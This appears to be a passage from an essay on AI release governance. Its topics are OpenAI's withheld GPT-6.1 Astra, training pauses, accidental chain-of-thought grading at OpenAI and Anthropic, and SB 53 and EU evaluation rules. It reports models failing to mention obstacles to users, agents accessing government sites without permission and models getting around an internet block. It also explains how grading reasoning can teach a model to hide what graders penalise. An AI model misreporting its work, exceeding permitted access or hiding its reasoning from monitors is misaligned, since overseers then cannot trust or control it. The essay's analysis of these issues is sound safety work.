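This fits the promise to treat deception as launch-blocking. It is weaker evidence for the promise about testers' impressions, because the model failed measured evaluations, so nobody had to overrule a good score. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful, since a launch that went wrong that week would have been extremely embarrassing. It had paused training the week before, after its agents accessed government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

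OpenAI released the next version seven weeks later. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, much as it had done with the goblins.

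Reporting honestly to the user was also one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. The lapse in GPT-6.2 may have been milder, the instructions may have been enough to bring the model up to standard, or OpenAI may have accepted the lapse in light of the model's improvements. OpenAI's statement on GPT-6.1 gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether the standard changed.

Jain's explanation suggests that the bar involves a trade-off. In comments reported by Sunil (2026) in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, she said the company has to find the right line between a model that stays within scope and one that is lazy when a task gets difficult. A model that gave up at every obstacle would do very well on a scope test. A launch-blocking check is an evaluation target and can go wrong in the same ways as any other, and engineers have a stronger reason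 to train for it than for a check that is only recorded.

### Schedules that moved

OpenAI moved its own deadlines several times in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while staff used smaller runs to look for evidence that the models behaved as intended. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored.

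Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after experimental models had got around a block on internet access, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the company now requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from staff to the public.

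OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Aviation and nuclear engineers already write safety cases, but OpenAI doubts it can yet make them as rigorous for AI.

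Reviewing a model before staff use it could especially help with objectives, because a team that finds a bad reward that early may still have time to change it and retrain. But OpenAI introduced these rules because of security incidents, and it has published no evidence that they have helped anyone catch a poorly chosen reward.

Both pauses also followed events that had already embarrassed the company. The pauses show that a schedule can move when *s* is high. OpenAI may also have had less to lose than usual by slowing down. According to Siddiqui (2026), *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, the company was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

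### A rule that nobody was checking

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. Researchers read it to check whether a model is planning to cheat. If the reward depends on what the reasoning contains, training may teach the model to leave out anything a grader penalizes, and the reasoning then becomes useless as a warning. OpenAI had a rule against such training for that reason.

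In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its training runs had broken the rule without anyone noticing. The language models that scored attempts in these runs could also see the reasoning behind them. The engineers had not chosen this as an objective. A grader normally receives a transcript, and presumably the reasoning stays in it unless someone removes it.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains that OpenAI found the accidental grading by building an automatic detector and running it on past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

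OpenAI concluded that the accident had probably done little damage, for two reasons. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they saw the reasoning. OpenAI's measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning also stayed about the same during the affected part of training. The company also repeated the training of a smaller model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and again found no effect.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and reckoned that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry about releasing the models. The remaining doubt comes from the size of modern training runs. OpenAI's comparison was too coarse to rule out that seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected attempts. If a run produces ten trillion tokens, as the reviewers suppose, that would be

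1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

That could be enough to teach a model something. For example, a model that very occasionally wrote about wanting power might learn to stop, and OpenAI's general measure might not change at all. The reviewers put the chance that the training suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

OpenAI shared a draft of the post with the reviewers before publishing it. They said it lacked crucial information, and staff added answers to their most important questions. The reviewers still thought the post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, partly because the company keeps the scale of its training secret.

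Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists a miscommunication that affected Claude Opus 4, a technical error near the end of training Opus 4.6, and another error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward in Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos. The last error went unnoticed for a long time, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process when it found the earlier one in Opus 4.6.

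Two companies broke this rule across several models, even though they cared about it and employed people who understood the reason for it. This is good evidence that a written rule isn't enough in a large training system. Web developers also often forgot protections they had to add themselves.

There is less evidence that a built-in check solves the problem. OpenAI's detector found old violations, but preventing new ones requires software that blocks or stops a run when a grader has access to the reasoning. If the detector only sends an alert, it is a recorded check, and somebody still has to act on it. Neither company has published counts of violations before and after a change to its software.

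Software can enforce this rule because there is a definite answer to whether a given piece of text reached a given grader. A similar check could show whether a team had tested its model on each group of patients, but no program can determine whether healthcare cost is a fair measure of need.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, places its strictest requirements on companies that develop the largest models and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer uses outside assessors and how it reviews its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy a frontier model". A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

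The law doesn't set a minimum number of days for testing or guarantee access for outside evaluators. But because a developer must comply with its own framework, the state can enforce a published promise of ten days' testing. This could also encourage companies to promise less. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government the power to verify their claims, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

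European rules go further on testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give evaluation teams adequate time, computing power and access to the model. They also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched and found no one qualified.

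OpenAI (2026) says its practices align with both the Californian law and the European code. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies these practices to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to models that only its staff use.

A team under pressure can still argue about what "adequate" time means. A bigger gap is that these rules focus on disasters. California defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A hospital algorithm that passes over Black patients, or a chatbot that flatters lonely people, would almost certainly fall outside that definition.

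### Evidence from medicine

Nobody seems to have compared similar AI launches with and without a check that can block release, or with more and less protected testing time. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a check can stop a launch, but since the public never used the model, nobody knows how much harm that prevented. The legal rules on evaluation time have a sensible rationale, but so far there is no evidence about whether they improve outcomes.

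Medicine has had similar rules for longer. US law sets deadlines by which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide on new drugs. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding holds, it supports giving evaluators a minimum amount of time instead of a deadline.

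Some evidence also supports fixing the measure of success in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart and lung trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand. Other things about the trials changed too, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing the outcome that looked best. An ML team that picks its evaluation target after seeing the scores can make the same kind of choice.

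### Costs, bargaining and rivals

The most obvious objection to delaying releases is that it hurts customers and companies. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warns that OpenAI's new safeguards mean longer waits for customers, and that the extra computing will squeeze margins and make it harder for newcomers to build leading models. These are real drawbacks, and small companies would feel them most. But users keep the old model while they wait, so a week's delay means they miss only a week of the new model's improvements. For a minor change to a chatbot's personality, that loss is probably small.

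Companies can also negotiate over the pass mark. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine companies' policies contained capability thresholds, and the companies write those policies themselves. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 while deciding how to handle a model that might have reached the framework's highest level. OpenAI was adding safeguards, and the framework needed revision because much of it dated from 2023. But a team under pressure could use the same freedom to lower the pass mark. California's law partly addresses this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

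The objection that rivals may not wait is harder to answer. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow down together under independent monitoring. Sunil reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea and that Mark Zuckerberg dismissed the need for it. The leading companies signed a joint letter on "pacing" their work, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

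Even so, OpenAI paused twice and withheld a finished model without waiting for its competitors to do the same. A company of its size therefore seems able to delay a launch by a few weeks, at least when the public is watching. A rule that applied to every company would make such delays easier, since no company would fall behind its competitors by complying. Most of the checks that would have exposed the flattering GPT-4o or the biased hospital software take days, far less time than these pauses lasted.
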